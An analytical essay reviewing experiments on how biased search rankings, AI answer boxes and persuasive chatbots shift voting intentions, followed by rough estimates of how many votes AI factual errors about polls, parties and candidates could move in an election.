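The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 parliamentary election, with eligible voters who were undecided and had not yet voted. The rankings favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral group. Participants rated their familiarity with the candidates between 7.7 and 8.5.

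Epstein and Robertson's main measure is vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage rise in the number of people favouring the promoted candidate:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people who favour that candidate before the search, and x′ is the number afterwards. If 50 of 100 people favour a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, VMP is 10/50, or 20%, but the candidate's share of the vote rises by only 10 percentage points.

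The table shows both measures for the people who saw biased rankings. The changes in points follow from the vote counts in the paper.

| Experiment | Participants | Support for the promoted candidate | VMP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 102 | 46% to 68% | 48.4% | 22 |
| San Diego, second | 102 | 44% to 72% | 63.3% | 28 |
| San Diego, third | 102 | 44% to 60% | 36.7% | 16 |
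| US, online | 2,100 | 50% to 69% | 37.1% | 19 |
| India | 2,150 | 34% to 37% | 10.6% | 3.6 |

The laboratory results are imprecise. In the first experiment, the 95% interval for VMP runs from 31% to 66%. The online experiment's estimate is much more precise, with an interval from 33.5% to 40.7%.

In that experiment, Gillard gained 25 points when the ranking favoured her, while Abbott gained 13 when it favoured him. But Gillard also gained six points in the control group, so the web pages were probably more favourable to her. After allowing for this, a favourable ranking added between 18 and 19 points for either candidate.

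Few people noticed the bias, particularly when the researchers disguised it. In the second and third experiments, they moved one result that favoured the opponent onto the first page. The share of participants who gave no sign of noticing rose from 75% in the first experiment to 85% in the second and 100% in the third. These shares are probably too high, because the researchers asked participants only whether anything about the rankings had bothered them.

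### Why the effect was smaller in India

The Indian participants knew the candidates and had heard weeks of campaigning, so a few web pages could add less to their knowledge. In the American online experiment, too, VMP was lower among people who said they knew the candidates (19.3%) than among those unfamiliar with them (38.7%).

Without a neutral group, the 3.6-point gain in India could include changes that would have happened anyway. It is better to compare people who saw a ranking that favoured a candidate with people who saw one that favoured a rival. On this comparison, favourable rankings gave Gandhi and Kejriwal about five points each and Modi almost seven. The gain over a balanced ranking would probably be smaller.

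Epstein and Robertson's best-known figures are higher than this. Their summary puts the possible shift among undecided voters at "20% or more", and they report that the Indian VMP rises from 10.6% to 19.8% when they exclude 56 participants who reacted against the rankings. The totals imply that 133 people switched to the promoted candidate and 56 switched away, a net gain of 77. They argue that a search engine could learn to show different results to people who react against the rankings.

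However, the researchers identified these 56 people by their final answers, and dropping everyone who moved the wrong way would produce a positive VMP even if people had changed their minds at random. An accidental error would reach both kinds of voter, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

Another frequently quoted figure, 80%, is the VMP among moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. The published interval, 62.5% to 97.5%, is what a rise from 20 supporters to 36 would give. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects in *Watching the watchers* that anyone who tests enough small groups will find a very large effect in one of them by chance. Zweig attributes the 80% to the Indian experiment, but the objection applies to either one. In India, VMP ranged from 72.7% among unemployed men in Kerala to −11.8% among conservative women.

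### How large a lead could a ranking overturn?

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn in a race between two candidates:

W = i × u × VMP

W is the margin as a share of all voters, i is the share of voters who use the internet, and u is the share of those users who are undecided.

Suppose an election has 10,000 voters, 80% of them use the internet, and 10% of those are undecided. That makes 800 undecided internet users, of whom 400 lean towards each candidate. If VMP is 25%, the promoted candidate gains 100 of these votes and the opponent loses 100. The margin changes by 200 votes, or 2% of the total.

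For three candidates, Epstein and Robertson put the margin at between 75% and 100% of the margin for two. The lower limit seems too high, because they calculate it for an even three-way split but assume that half of the undecided voters, rather than a third, start with the promoted candidate. With a third, the lower limit is 50%.

Zweig argues that VMP exaggerates the effect because it adds up the gains from promoting each candidate, although a real manipulator would promote only one. Zweig calculates that the Indian rankings moved 2% to 4% of participants, depending on the candidate. That range describes the Indian result more clearly than a VMP of 10.6%.

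But VMP does not count the gains twice, because it also adds up the promoted candidates' starting support. This makes it an average rate of growth. It is larger than the gain in points because it divides by the candidate's starting supporters, not by all participants. Epstein and Robertson are partly to blame for the confusion, since they also describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Zweig shows why this is wrong with an invented case in which each promoted candidate goes from 200 to 420 supporters out of 600. VMP is then 110%, which cannot be a proportion of voters.

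The formula's arithmetic is correct for two evenly matched candidates, but it depends on two weaker assumptions. Every undecided voter online has to see information that favours the same candidate, and the effect has to last until they vote.

### Warnings and balanced results

Epstein, Robertson and two researchers at Northeastern University found the effect again in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017). They ran three experiments about the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband, with 1,200 people each, in the days before the vote. About 86% of the participants were in the United States.

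| What participants saw with the biased results | VMP |
|---|---|
| No warning | 39.0% |
| A banner naming the candidate whom the results favoured | 22.1% |
| The banner and a label on every result | 13.8% |

If participants were split about evenly between the candidates at the start, these figures correspond to gains of roughly 20, 11 and 7 points. The labels seem to have worked partly by sending people further down the list, where the results favoured the other candidate. Only a list that alternated between the candidates removed the effect completely.

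The result without a warning is almost the same as in the Australian experiments, although participants knew Cameron moderately well, rating their familiarity with him at 5.2 out of 10 on average. Familiarity may not be the only reason for the small effect in India, then. Most participants in the British experiments had no vote in the election, while the Indians were making a real choice.

Without a warning, people who noticed the bias moved further towards the promoted candidate than those who didn't, with a VMP of 67.9% compared with 36.8%. The same pattern appeared in 2015. The researchers suggest that people trust rankings so much that they take a one-sided list as a sign that the candidate is better.

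These warnings told people exactly which candidate the results favoured. They would be hard to copy for accidental errors in AI answers, because whoever wrote the warning would already have to know what was wrong with the answer. A general notice that an assistant can make mistakes is closer to the warnings that Ludolph and colleagues tested in searches about vaccination. According to Epstein and colleagues, that study found that general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless clear factual information came with them.

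### A single answer

An AI assistant usually gives one answer instead of a list. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this format before ChatGPT existed, using answer boxes above search results and a simulated voice assistant. The title refers to the influence of such answers on opinions and behaviour. The three experiments had 1,736 American participants and again used Australian elections.

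The first two experiments used the Kadoodle search engine and the candidates from 2010. In the first, adding a biased answer box to equally biased search results raised VMP only from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who saw the box opened an average of 3.35 results instead of 4.25. In the second, the search results were balanced and only the box was biased, but VMP was still 38.6%.

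The text in the boxes was much more direct than a typical factual answer. One box called Abbott "the better candidate" and then quoted criticism of Gillard. An assistant that misstates a poll figure or a candidate's record does not usually tell the user whom to prefer, so this experiment tested something closer to bad voting advice than to a factual error.

The third experiment tests something closer to an error about a candidate. Its 1,138 participants chose questions from a list of ten about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the main candidates in Australia's 2019 election, and heard answers. One question asked which candidate favoured a stronger relationship with the United States. Some participants heard that Morrison did, while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. Others heard the same answer with the names swapped. The two versions contradict each other, so at least some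 participants probably heard false information about the candidates' positions.

| Spoken answers | People who heard biased answers | VMP | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 142 | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| Four | 153 | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| Four, one of them favouring the opponent | 156 | 59.2% | 5.1% |
| Six | 145 | 65.8% | 40.7% |
| Six, one of them favouring the opponent | 154 | 50.0% | 7.1% |

If about half of the participants preferred each candidate at the start, one answer shifted the vote by roughly 22 points. In the control groups, where answers favoured neither candidate overall, the vote changed by at most about 7%.

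The participants' weak preferences help explain such a large effect. On a scale from −5 to 5, where 5 meant a strong preference for the promoted candidate, a single spoken answer moved their average self-rating from 0.61 to 1.70. People near the middle still had to name one candidate, so a small shift in preference could reverse their choice.

The answer box also changed votes, but people's ratings of how much they liked and trusted each candidate did not shift significantly towards the promoted one. Participants may have followed the only advice they had, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

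Noticing the bias sometimes protected people, unlike in the experiments with biased rankings. Among people who heard four answers on the same side, VMP was 21.7% for those who noticed the bias and 75.0% for those who did not. With six answers, the two groups hardly differed. Someone who hears only one answer has little chance of noticing bias because they have nothing to compare it with.

### Why people trust the first answer

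Epstein and colleagues believe that ordinary searches train people to trust the first results. They say about 86% of searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is reliably near the top. People then apply the same trust to questions without a simple answer, such as which candidate is better.

Epstein, Lothringer and Zankich tested this idea with 551 American voters, in a study Epstein also included in the Senate testimony. Before researching two candidates, each person looked up the answers to five simple questions. The correct answer was always in the first result for one group and never in the first two results for the other. Biased results then shifted 34.6% of votes in the first group and 17.1% in the second.

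These figures cover only the 355 people who answered all five questions correctly. People in the second group had to read past the top results to do that, so those who succeeded may have been more careful searchers to begin with. This selection, rather than a loss of trust, could explain part of the difference.

The explanation fits AI assistants well. After months of correct answers about recipes, spelling and train times, a person has good reason to trust the next answer, and most people who use chatbots for politics say they trust them. But the sources for polls and candidate lists change, unlike those for everyday questions. Trust built on easy questions could therefore make people less careful with the answers most likely to be wrong.

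### Well-known candidates and repeated searches

Most of the large effects involve candidates whom participants hardly knew. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) reports an experiment on the 2016 US presidential race. It analysed answers from 528 Americans who had not yet decided between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton and who rated their familiarity with both at about 8 out of 10.

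One biased search produced a VMP of 11.5%, close to the Indian result and equal to a gain of about six points. Other participants searched three times with the same bias. Their VMP was 14.3% after the first search, 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third, when the gain was about 11 points. Epstein and colleagues call this growth the multiple exposure effect. VMP also rose with repetition in two further experiments, from 49.7% to 69.1% with biased posts and from 72.1% to 98.6% with biased spoken answers.

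With a VMP of 11.5%, the formula implies that biased results could overturn a lead of 0.9% of the vote, compared with 2% in the earlier example. The 0.9% figure assumes that 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided.

The growth with repetition is only partly relevant to AI errors. In the second search, 20 of the 30 results were new, so participants were reading additional arguments for the same candidate. A voter who asks an assistant the same question three times and gets the same wrong poll figure learns nothing new from the second and third answers. Repetition could still make the figure more believable. Epstein and colleagues cite research in which people believed repeated statements more than new ones, even when the statements were false.

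Answering the same questions more than once also gave participants more chances to guess the study's purpose. About a quarter of those who saw biased search results appeared to notice the bias. The researchers did not register their methods in advance, which left them freer to choose what to analyse.

### From the laboratory to an election

In these experiments, the search engine was the participants' only source of information. They could not follow links out of it, and in some experiments they could not change the search terms. During a campaign, real voters also see news, advertisements and friends' opinions, and many of these will contradict a biased answer.

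Epstein and Robertson cite an estimate of a biased source's effect under normal conditions from DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), who found that the arrival of the Fox News television channel shifted between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates. Epstein and Robertson argue that search engines could have a larger effect because one company dominates the market in most countries, so rival candidates have no equally powerful way to respond. That may be true of deliberate manipulation, but other sources might still correct an ordinary mistake about a well-known politician.

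The researchers also measured votes immediately after the search. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect could be temporary and that attitude changes produced in a laboratory sometimes last only hours. They argue that real voters would see biased results repeatedly over weeks or months, which should strengthen the effect. The multiple exposure experiments partly support this, since more biased material produced a larger shift, but nobody checked whether the shift lasted until the next day.

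Real search results are also unlikely to be as one-sided as the experimental ones. In the British experiments, the first result that favoured the other candidate ranked 16th, on the third page. Epstein and colleagues monitored more than 1.5 million pieces of online content before US elections and claim to have found a political bias strong enough to have shifted millions of votes. In *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (Los Angeles Times, 2019), Ramesh Srinivasan of the University of California, Los Angeles, said the general problem was extremely important, but he was not convinced that search engines were harming Republicans.

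Epstein goes further in a ProMarket article, where he writes that Google has likely been determining the outcomes of more than 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper has a similar figure, but it is the share of national elections with margins under 3%, which is nearly 25%. To show that Google decided these close elections, Epstein would also need evidence that its search results favoured the eventual winner in each one and changed enough votes to decide it.

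Another weakness is the lack of independent tests. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes itself as the 13th study in the group's series. Another study in the series, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, closely replicates the original. Studies by the same people with similar software can repeat the same flaws. The collaboration with Northeastern University reduces this concern for the ranking experiments, but not for the single-answer experiments.

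Epstein and colleagues respond that other researchers have fully or partly replicated the effect. The six studies listed in the 2022 paper include two on vaccination and one each on medical treatments, rating platforms, the credibility of search results and Google's selection of news. These studies support the broader claim that the order and presentation of results influence people, but they are not six independent tests of whether a ranking changes votes. In one of the vaccination studies, by Ludolph and colleagues, people who saw clearer information in a Google information box became more knowledgeable and less sceptical about vaccination. This is independent evidence that a prominent answer can change beliefs, in this case for the better.

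In independent trials by the UK AI Security Institute, people who researched political issues with ordinary search engines changed their opinions only slightly. They were not choosing between candidates, but the result suggests that ordinary search is far less persuasive than results arranged to favour one side.

### When errors favour both sides

The American online experiment also shows that biased search results can change individual votes with little effect on the total when they favour each side equally. Of the 1,400 people who saw biased results, half saw results favouring Gillard and half saw results favouring Abbott. The rankings changed at least 260 votes, but Gillard's support across all 1,400 people rose by 6.0 points, close to the 6.3-point rise in the control group, which saw balanced results.

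Accidental errors could cancel out in the same way, unless they favour the same candidates. Outdated lists and polls, for example, can favour established candidates over newcomers. Epstein and Robertson describe a similar risk with search engines, which rank websites partly by popularity. A popular candidate may rise in the results, attract more supporters and then rise further without anyone intending it. The researchers call their mathematical model of this process highly conjectural.

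The experiments are most relevant when an assistant repeats a false claim to many voters in one local race, such as a school board election. Those voters may know as little about the candidates as Americans knew about Morrison and Shorten. In that case, a reasonable upper limit is a gain of about 20 votes per hundred people who believe the answer. The usual effect should be well below that, because some of those people will hear about the candidates elsewhere or forget the answer before they vote, and most factual errors favour a candidate less openly than the answers in these experiments did.

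## Do conversations with chatbots shift votes?

Talking to a chatbot that argues for a candidate changes how some people say they will vote. In the largest experiments, a short conversation gained the candidate one to two votes per hundred people in the 2024 US presidential race and five to seven in Canada's 2025 election. A chatbot that only answered questions from an official voter guide had no clear effect on how Californians voted. A single mistake in an otherwise neutral answer should usually move fewer votes than deliberate argument. This expectation does not apply to false poll figures, wrong voting dates or mistakes about candidates the voter knows nothing about.

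### Experiments in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans exchanged messages with a chatbot before the 2024 US election. The chatbot was randomly assigned to promote either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants first rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump), estimated how likely they were to vote, and said whom they would choose if the election were that day. They also wrote about the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, for the chatbot to use in its arguments. After a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes, they answered the questions again.

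The researchers ran similar experiments in 2025 with 1,530 people before Canada's federal election and 2,118 before Poland's presidential election. The table shows how far apart people ended up after talking to chatbots on opposite sides. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were free to use facts.

| Election | Difference in ratings (0–100) | Difference in stated votes |
|---|---|---|
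| US, 2024 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1 points, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | Mark Carney 8.4 points, Pierre Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 9.9 | Rafał Trzaskowski 9.5 points, Karol Nawrocki 6.3 |

In all three countries studied in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, stated votes moved roughly as much as ratings did. A referee had objected in the paper's published peer reviews that ratings can shift without changing any votes.

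The differences in the table are larger than the effect of one chatbot because they add together the effects of the chatbots supporting each candidate. From before the conversation to after it, the share of people choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. Nobody in the candidate experiments had a neutral conversation for comparison, so these figures may include people who would have changed their answers anyway.

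Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. Biased search results also had less effect on people who knew the candidates well. But the three countries differ in other ways, including how many parties compete and how polarised voters are, so comparing them can't show why the effect was smaller.

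The same explanation fits an experiment in which researchers asked 501 people about a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without a strong opinion, those who talked to a chatbot in favour of the measure rated it 22.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who talked to a chatbot against it. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot in favour were 14.8 points more supportive than those who talked to a control chatbot, though that estimate is based on only 99 people.

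The American chatbots also urged people who already supported the chatbot's candidate to vote and tried to dissuade the opponent's supporters from voting. The encouragement raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points out of 100. The discouragement had no measurable effect, which suggests that it is hard to talk committed voters out of voting, though a false voting date can still make them miss the vote.

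### What remains after a month

More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the original change in ratings remained. They got this figure by comparing each person's immediate change with that person's change by the follow-up.

This method can mistake noise for lasting persuasion. Suppose someone meant to choose 50 on the scale before the conversation but chose 60 by mistake, then chose 50 right after it and again a month later. The chatbot would appear to have shifted that person's rating by ten points for at least a month, even if it had no effect. The researchers adjusted for people's first ratings, but that doesn't fully remove the problem.

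Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids it. By that measure, 26% of the effect on ratings remained, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. The results for votes are inconsistent. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, but the two groups no longer differed in how likely they were to choose Trump.

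Larger experiments on policy opinions make it more believable that some of the effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) contacted British participants again a month after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Opinions on policies may be easier to change lastingly than a choice between two famous politicians, so a third is a reasonable guess for how much of the effect on votes lasts, and probably a generous one for a US presidential election.

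### Are false claims more persuasive than true ones?

The British experiments, published in the journal Science, mainly examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In them, 76,977 adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after. The researchers used AI models to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of the results with the judgements of professional fact-checkers.

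The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the models less accurate. With a recent version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%.

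A method that selected whichever reply seemed most likely to persuade also reduced accuracy, but by less. For open models from Meta, it increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

This pattern may arise because false claims can be more striking than the truth, and so more persuasive. Or a model that has to produce many claims may run out of true ones, in which case the errors are a side effect. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they told a Meta model to use made-up information, it became 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. Among conversations with the same number of claims, they found no sign that those with more false claims were more persuasive.

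David Rand, a researcher on both the British experiments and the election experiments, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because instructing the chatbot to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. People in the two groups therefore read very similar conversations, and the test can't show what effect one well-chosen lie would have.

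The election experiments had similar results. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's, but the pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive. In Canada and Poland, the chatbot for the right-wing candidate also scored lower, but only by a few points. However, these scores reflect more than factual errors. One passage praising Harris's transparency scored 0 out of 100, mainly because the AI model that checked it rated it subjective and biased.

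Voters could get some of the same kinds of mistakes from an AI assistant. For example, the pro-Harris chatbot wrote that Harris supported Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan she no longer backed in 2024. It made this mistake even though it could search the web and had instructions to stick to facts.

People respond to factual claims, whether or not the claims are true. Telling chatbots not to use facts or evidence reduced the gap in ratings between opposite chatbots from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. A referee noted that the instruction also banned critical thinking and reasoned argument, so the loss of facts may not explain the whole drop. Telling the Polish chatbots not to tailor their arguments to the person made no clear difference.

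An accidental false claim probably persuades about as well as a true one with the same implications for the candidate. Most people who read that Harris supported Medicare for All couldn't tell from the sentence that it was out of date.

### Hidden leanings and real actions

AI assistants do not announce that they favour a candidate, so it matters whether people in these experiments knew what the chatbot was trying to do. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the paper's supplement, the American participants read beforehand that the AI was neutral and learned about its instructions only afterwards. The American results therefore show the effect of a chatbot with an undisclosed lean, although many participants must have noticed that it kept praising the same candidate.

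Such a lean may have less effect outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which two months of covert persuasion barely changed people's political views. This is some evidence against the idea that small effects from single conversations add up as people keep using the same assistant.

The election experiments did not measure actual votes. Lin and colleagues revealed the chatbots' instructions to participants before election day to avoid influencing the result. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people, that measured other actions. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points.

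That is a larger change than any of the shifts in candidate choice, but signing a petition takes a moment and commits people to little, whereas a voter has to act days or weeks later, after hearing from the other side. The same experiments found no correlation between how much AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. A shift in opinion after a conversation is therefore a poor guide to what people will do, and could overstate or understate the change in their behaviour.

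### A chatbot built on the voter guide

One experiment tested a chatbot meant to inform voters without favouring a side. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 Californians in October 2024 and assigned each to one of three propositions on the state ballot, to raise the minimum wage, to allow more rent control or to increase penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half the participants could read the state's official voter guide online. The others could question BallotBot, a chatbot based on a small version of GPT-4o that drew its answers from the same guide.

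BallotBot users answered in-depth questions correctly 18% more often than readers of the guide, and did so 10% faster. Accuracy did not differ on basic questions, which the opening of the guide covered. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. When they could look up something that mattered to their own decision, they spent 80% longer on it.

A week later, both groups took a similar quiz without help and scored about the same. Perhaps the BallotBot users had forgotten the details, or the other group had caught up, since everyone could keep using their guide or chatbot between the two quizzes. If people forget correct details this quickly, they may also forget a wrong one before they vote. But a bad impression of a candidate can last longer, as the experiments with refuted accusations showed.

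The day after the election, the researchers asked participants whether and how they had voted. BallotBot had no statistically significant effect on turnout or on the share voting yes. These answers are closer to real votes than the voting intentions measured in the other experiments, because participants had already made their choice.

However, the result for votes is imprecise. With about 730 people in each group at the start, a simple comparison could easily miss a difference of five points. There was also little reason to expect a difference, because both groups got the same information from a guide that prints arguments for and against each proposition. The experiment suggests that asking a chatbot instead of reading the guide does not in itself push votes in one direction. It did not test the effect of wrong answers, because Ash and colleagues designed BallotBot to avoid them.

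BallotBot also had a better source than an ordinary assistant does. It used California's single official voter guide, which doesn't change during the campaign, while an ordinary assistant's answers about polls and candidates depend on what a search finds.

### Why a mistake should change fewer votes than an argument

A persuasive chatbot argues for one side throughout a conversation, whereas an ordinary AI error is often a single sentence in an otherwise correct, neutral answer. If the assistant gets a candidate's tax policy wrong, it doesn't go on to explain why that policy should decide the voter's choice, or respond when the voter disagrees.

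We can roughly estimate how many votes a single claim might shift. The conversations in the British experiments contained 5.6 checkable claims on average. If the American election chatbots made about as many, and each claim contributed equally, a gain of two votes per hundred people would come to about a third of a vote per claim. The Canadian gains would come to about one vote per claim. These numbers fit the earlier estimate that a false claim about a candidate in a well-covered general election loses that candidate between zero and one vote per hundred people who believe it.

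The calculation is crude, partly because persuasion doesn't grow in proportion to the number of claims. In the British experiments, each additional claim was associated with only 0.3 points more movement in opinion, far less than the total effect divided by the number of claims. This could mean that the first few claims produce most of the effect, in which case a single error might matter more than an equal share of the effect would suggest.

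Short texts can also persuade. In the same experiments, reading a 200-word message from an AI model moved opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive exchanges over a generic message.

Length and speed seem to matter, though. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against champion debaters on British policy issues. The models normally wrote about 300 words per reply and answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to about 50 words and a human typing speed, the models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Even the short replies argued for one side, so these results are an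 upper limit for the effect of a neutral answer with one mistake in it.

Like other survey experiments, these probably overstate the effects of everyday use. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may be easier to persuade than others. They add that it would also be hard to get a candidate's opponents to talk to such a chatbot during a campaign.

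However, voters might find a false detail in a neutral answer more believable than the same detail in a speech for a candidate. Voters who choose to ask an assistant about politics mostly trust it, and in the Canadian experiment, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. Voters also have less reason to be on guard when an answer isn't meant to persuade them. Nobody has tested whether being more believable makes up for a neutral answer's lack of an argument.

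The limit is most reliable for ordinary mistakes about well-known candidates and much less reliable for invented scandals. The chatbots in the election experiments had instructions to be positive and fact-based, so they were unlikely to make up a bribery case, and an average over many mild claims is weak evidence about the effect of one shocking claim. The limit also fails when voters know almost nothing else about the candidates. In the answer bot experiments, a single spoken answer about two Australian politicians shifted more votes than any of these conversations did.

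It also doesn't apply to false poll figures in a race with several candidates. The persuasive chatbots had to make people like a different candidate better, which is difficult when opinions are firm. But Dana, the voter who wanted to stop Hart, switched from Ruiz to Cole because of an outdated poll, while still liking Ruiz best.

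## How large could the effect on an election be?

Scattered AI errors about who is ahead probably shift the margin of a large election by about a thousandth of a percentage point. If an AI summary gives many voters the same wrong figure, the shift could reach a tenth of a point, or exceed half a point in a three-way race where the error changes which challenger seems stronger. In a local race, an invented scandal could shift the margin by a quarter of a point if a rumour leads many voters to ask about it. Each figure is the product of several estimates, some of them guesses, so it could be ten times too high or too low.

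### The formula and its inputs

A rough estimate follows from multiplying the number of voters by the share who get through each step:

Votes moved = voters × share who use AI × share who ask × share given the error × share who believe it × change in the chance of voting a given way × net direction

Each percentage-point change in the chance of voting a given way means one changed vote per hundred people who believe the error. A voter who switches from Ruiz to Hart moves the margin between them by two votes, because Ruiz loses one and Hart gains one. A Ruiz supporter who stays at home or switches to Cole moves it by only one.

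Unlike the formula for biased rankings in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, this one allows for errors that cancel.

The table shows starting values for an error about who is leading in the polls.

| Input | Starting value | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for election information | 20% | 20% in the UK, 8% in the US | Measured |
| Ask who is ahead | 25% | No survey has asked | Assumed |
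| Get a wrong figure | 30% | Nine of 12 answers in 2023, about one in ten on other election questions in 2026 | Partly measured |
| Believe it | 50% | 59% of US users trust AI's political information | Assumed |
| Votes changed per 100 believers | 3 | 0 to 3, with a best guess of 1 | Estimated from experiments |
| Net direction | 0.5 | A few individual cases | Assumed |

Even the usage figures depend on what researchers count. The 8% of adults that Van Green reports for the US midterms rises to 15% when only chatbot users are counted. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report. That is consistent with the finding that about 3% of adults sought such advice from chatbots, because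 a person may have hundreds of conversations during a campaign and ask for voting advice in only one.

A reasonable guess is that half of users would believe a wrong answer. Most users say they trust the answers, but Luxton and colleagues found that 48% of Scots aged 16 to 24 considered AI's political information biased. That share was higher than in the population as a whole, although young people use AI more.

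Multiplying averages also assumes that the people who reach each step are typical of those at the step before. People who ask who is ahead may follow politics closely and have firm views, which would make the true effect smaller than the estimate. The effect would be larger if undecided voters ask more often than others.

The formula compares a wrong answer with a right one, but a voter without an assistant might have found the same outdated poll through an ordinary search, in which case the assistant adds no harm. Assistants also correct some false beliefs, as the AISI trials showed. The estimates below therefore describe the harm from errors, not AI's overall effect on an election.

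### A wrong poll lead

Suppose 1,000,000 people vote in a race between two candidates. At the starting values, 200,000 of them use AI for election information, 50,000 ask who is ahead, 15,000 get a wrong figure and 7,500 believe it. If 3 in every 100 believers switch their vote, 225 votes switch. With a net direction of 0.5, one candidate gains about 112 more of these votes than the other. Each switch also takes a vote from the other candidate, so the margin moves by 225 votes, or 0.02 percentage points.

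Three of the inputs are probably too high, at least for the United States. Pew's 8% is a better estimate of usage than 20%, and the best guess for the effect is one vote per hundred, not three.

The 30% error rate is close to Forum AI's 36% for election answers, but the 36% counts any mistake in an answer. Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on questions about how to vote. In that test, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter. I think 10% is a more reasonable guess for how often a chatbot gives a poll figure that is wrong enough to matter.

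With these three changes, one candidate gains about five votes, and the margin moves by ten votes in a million, or 0.001 points.

### A party just above the threshold

Suppose a party has 6% of a million votes, or 60,000 supporters. 20% of them use AI for election information, and a quarter of those ask how the party is doing. Three-quarters of the answers wrongly put it at 4%, below a 5% threshold. If half of the people who get that figure believe it and 20% of the believers abandon the party, it loses 225 votes, or 0.02 percentage points.

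A party with 6% would still win its seats. At these rates, the error would keep a party out of parliament only if it would otherwise have won between 50,000 and about 50,190 votes (5% to 5.02%). Very few parties finish that close to the threshold. One that did would lose all its seats, about five in a parliament of 100, because it lost fewer than 200 votes.

Two of these inputs, the error rate and the desertion rate, are high. The error rate comes from Bing Chat's answers about Bavaria in 2023, and Meffert and Gschwend's experiment found no clear increase in desertion. If 10% of answers are wrong and 10% of believers desert, the party loses 15 votes. Rental votes could make up for some of that loss.

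### An invented scandal in a local race

Now suppose 10,000 people vote in a local race. A fifth use AI for election information, half of those ask about a particular candidate, and 10% of the answers contain an invented scandal. That means 100 people read about the scandal. Suppose half of them believe it. If 20% of the believers switch from the candidate to the main rival, the candidate loses ten votes and the margin moves by 20 votes, or 0.2 percentage points.

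For a little-known candidate, a rate of 10% seems more plausible than 20%. The 20% is about as large as the effects in the experiments with biased spoken answers, which are an upper limit. It also applies to everyone who believes the story, including people who would never have voted for the candidate. If only half of the 50 believers were supporters, ten switches would mean that 40% of the supporters switched.

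The other inputs are also too high for ordinary questions. About 5% of US adults used chatbots to look up candidates' lives and careers before the midterms, and fewer will have looked up any one local candidate. In the British test that Local Government Lawyer describes, only about 0.5% of answers contained an invented scandal. With these values, candidates would lose a total of about one vote to invented scandals across eight such races.

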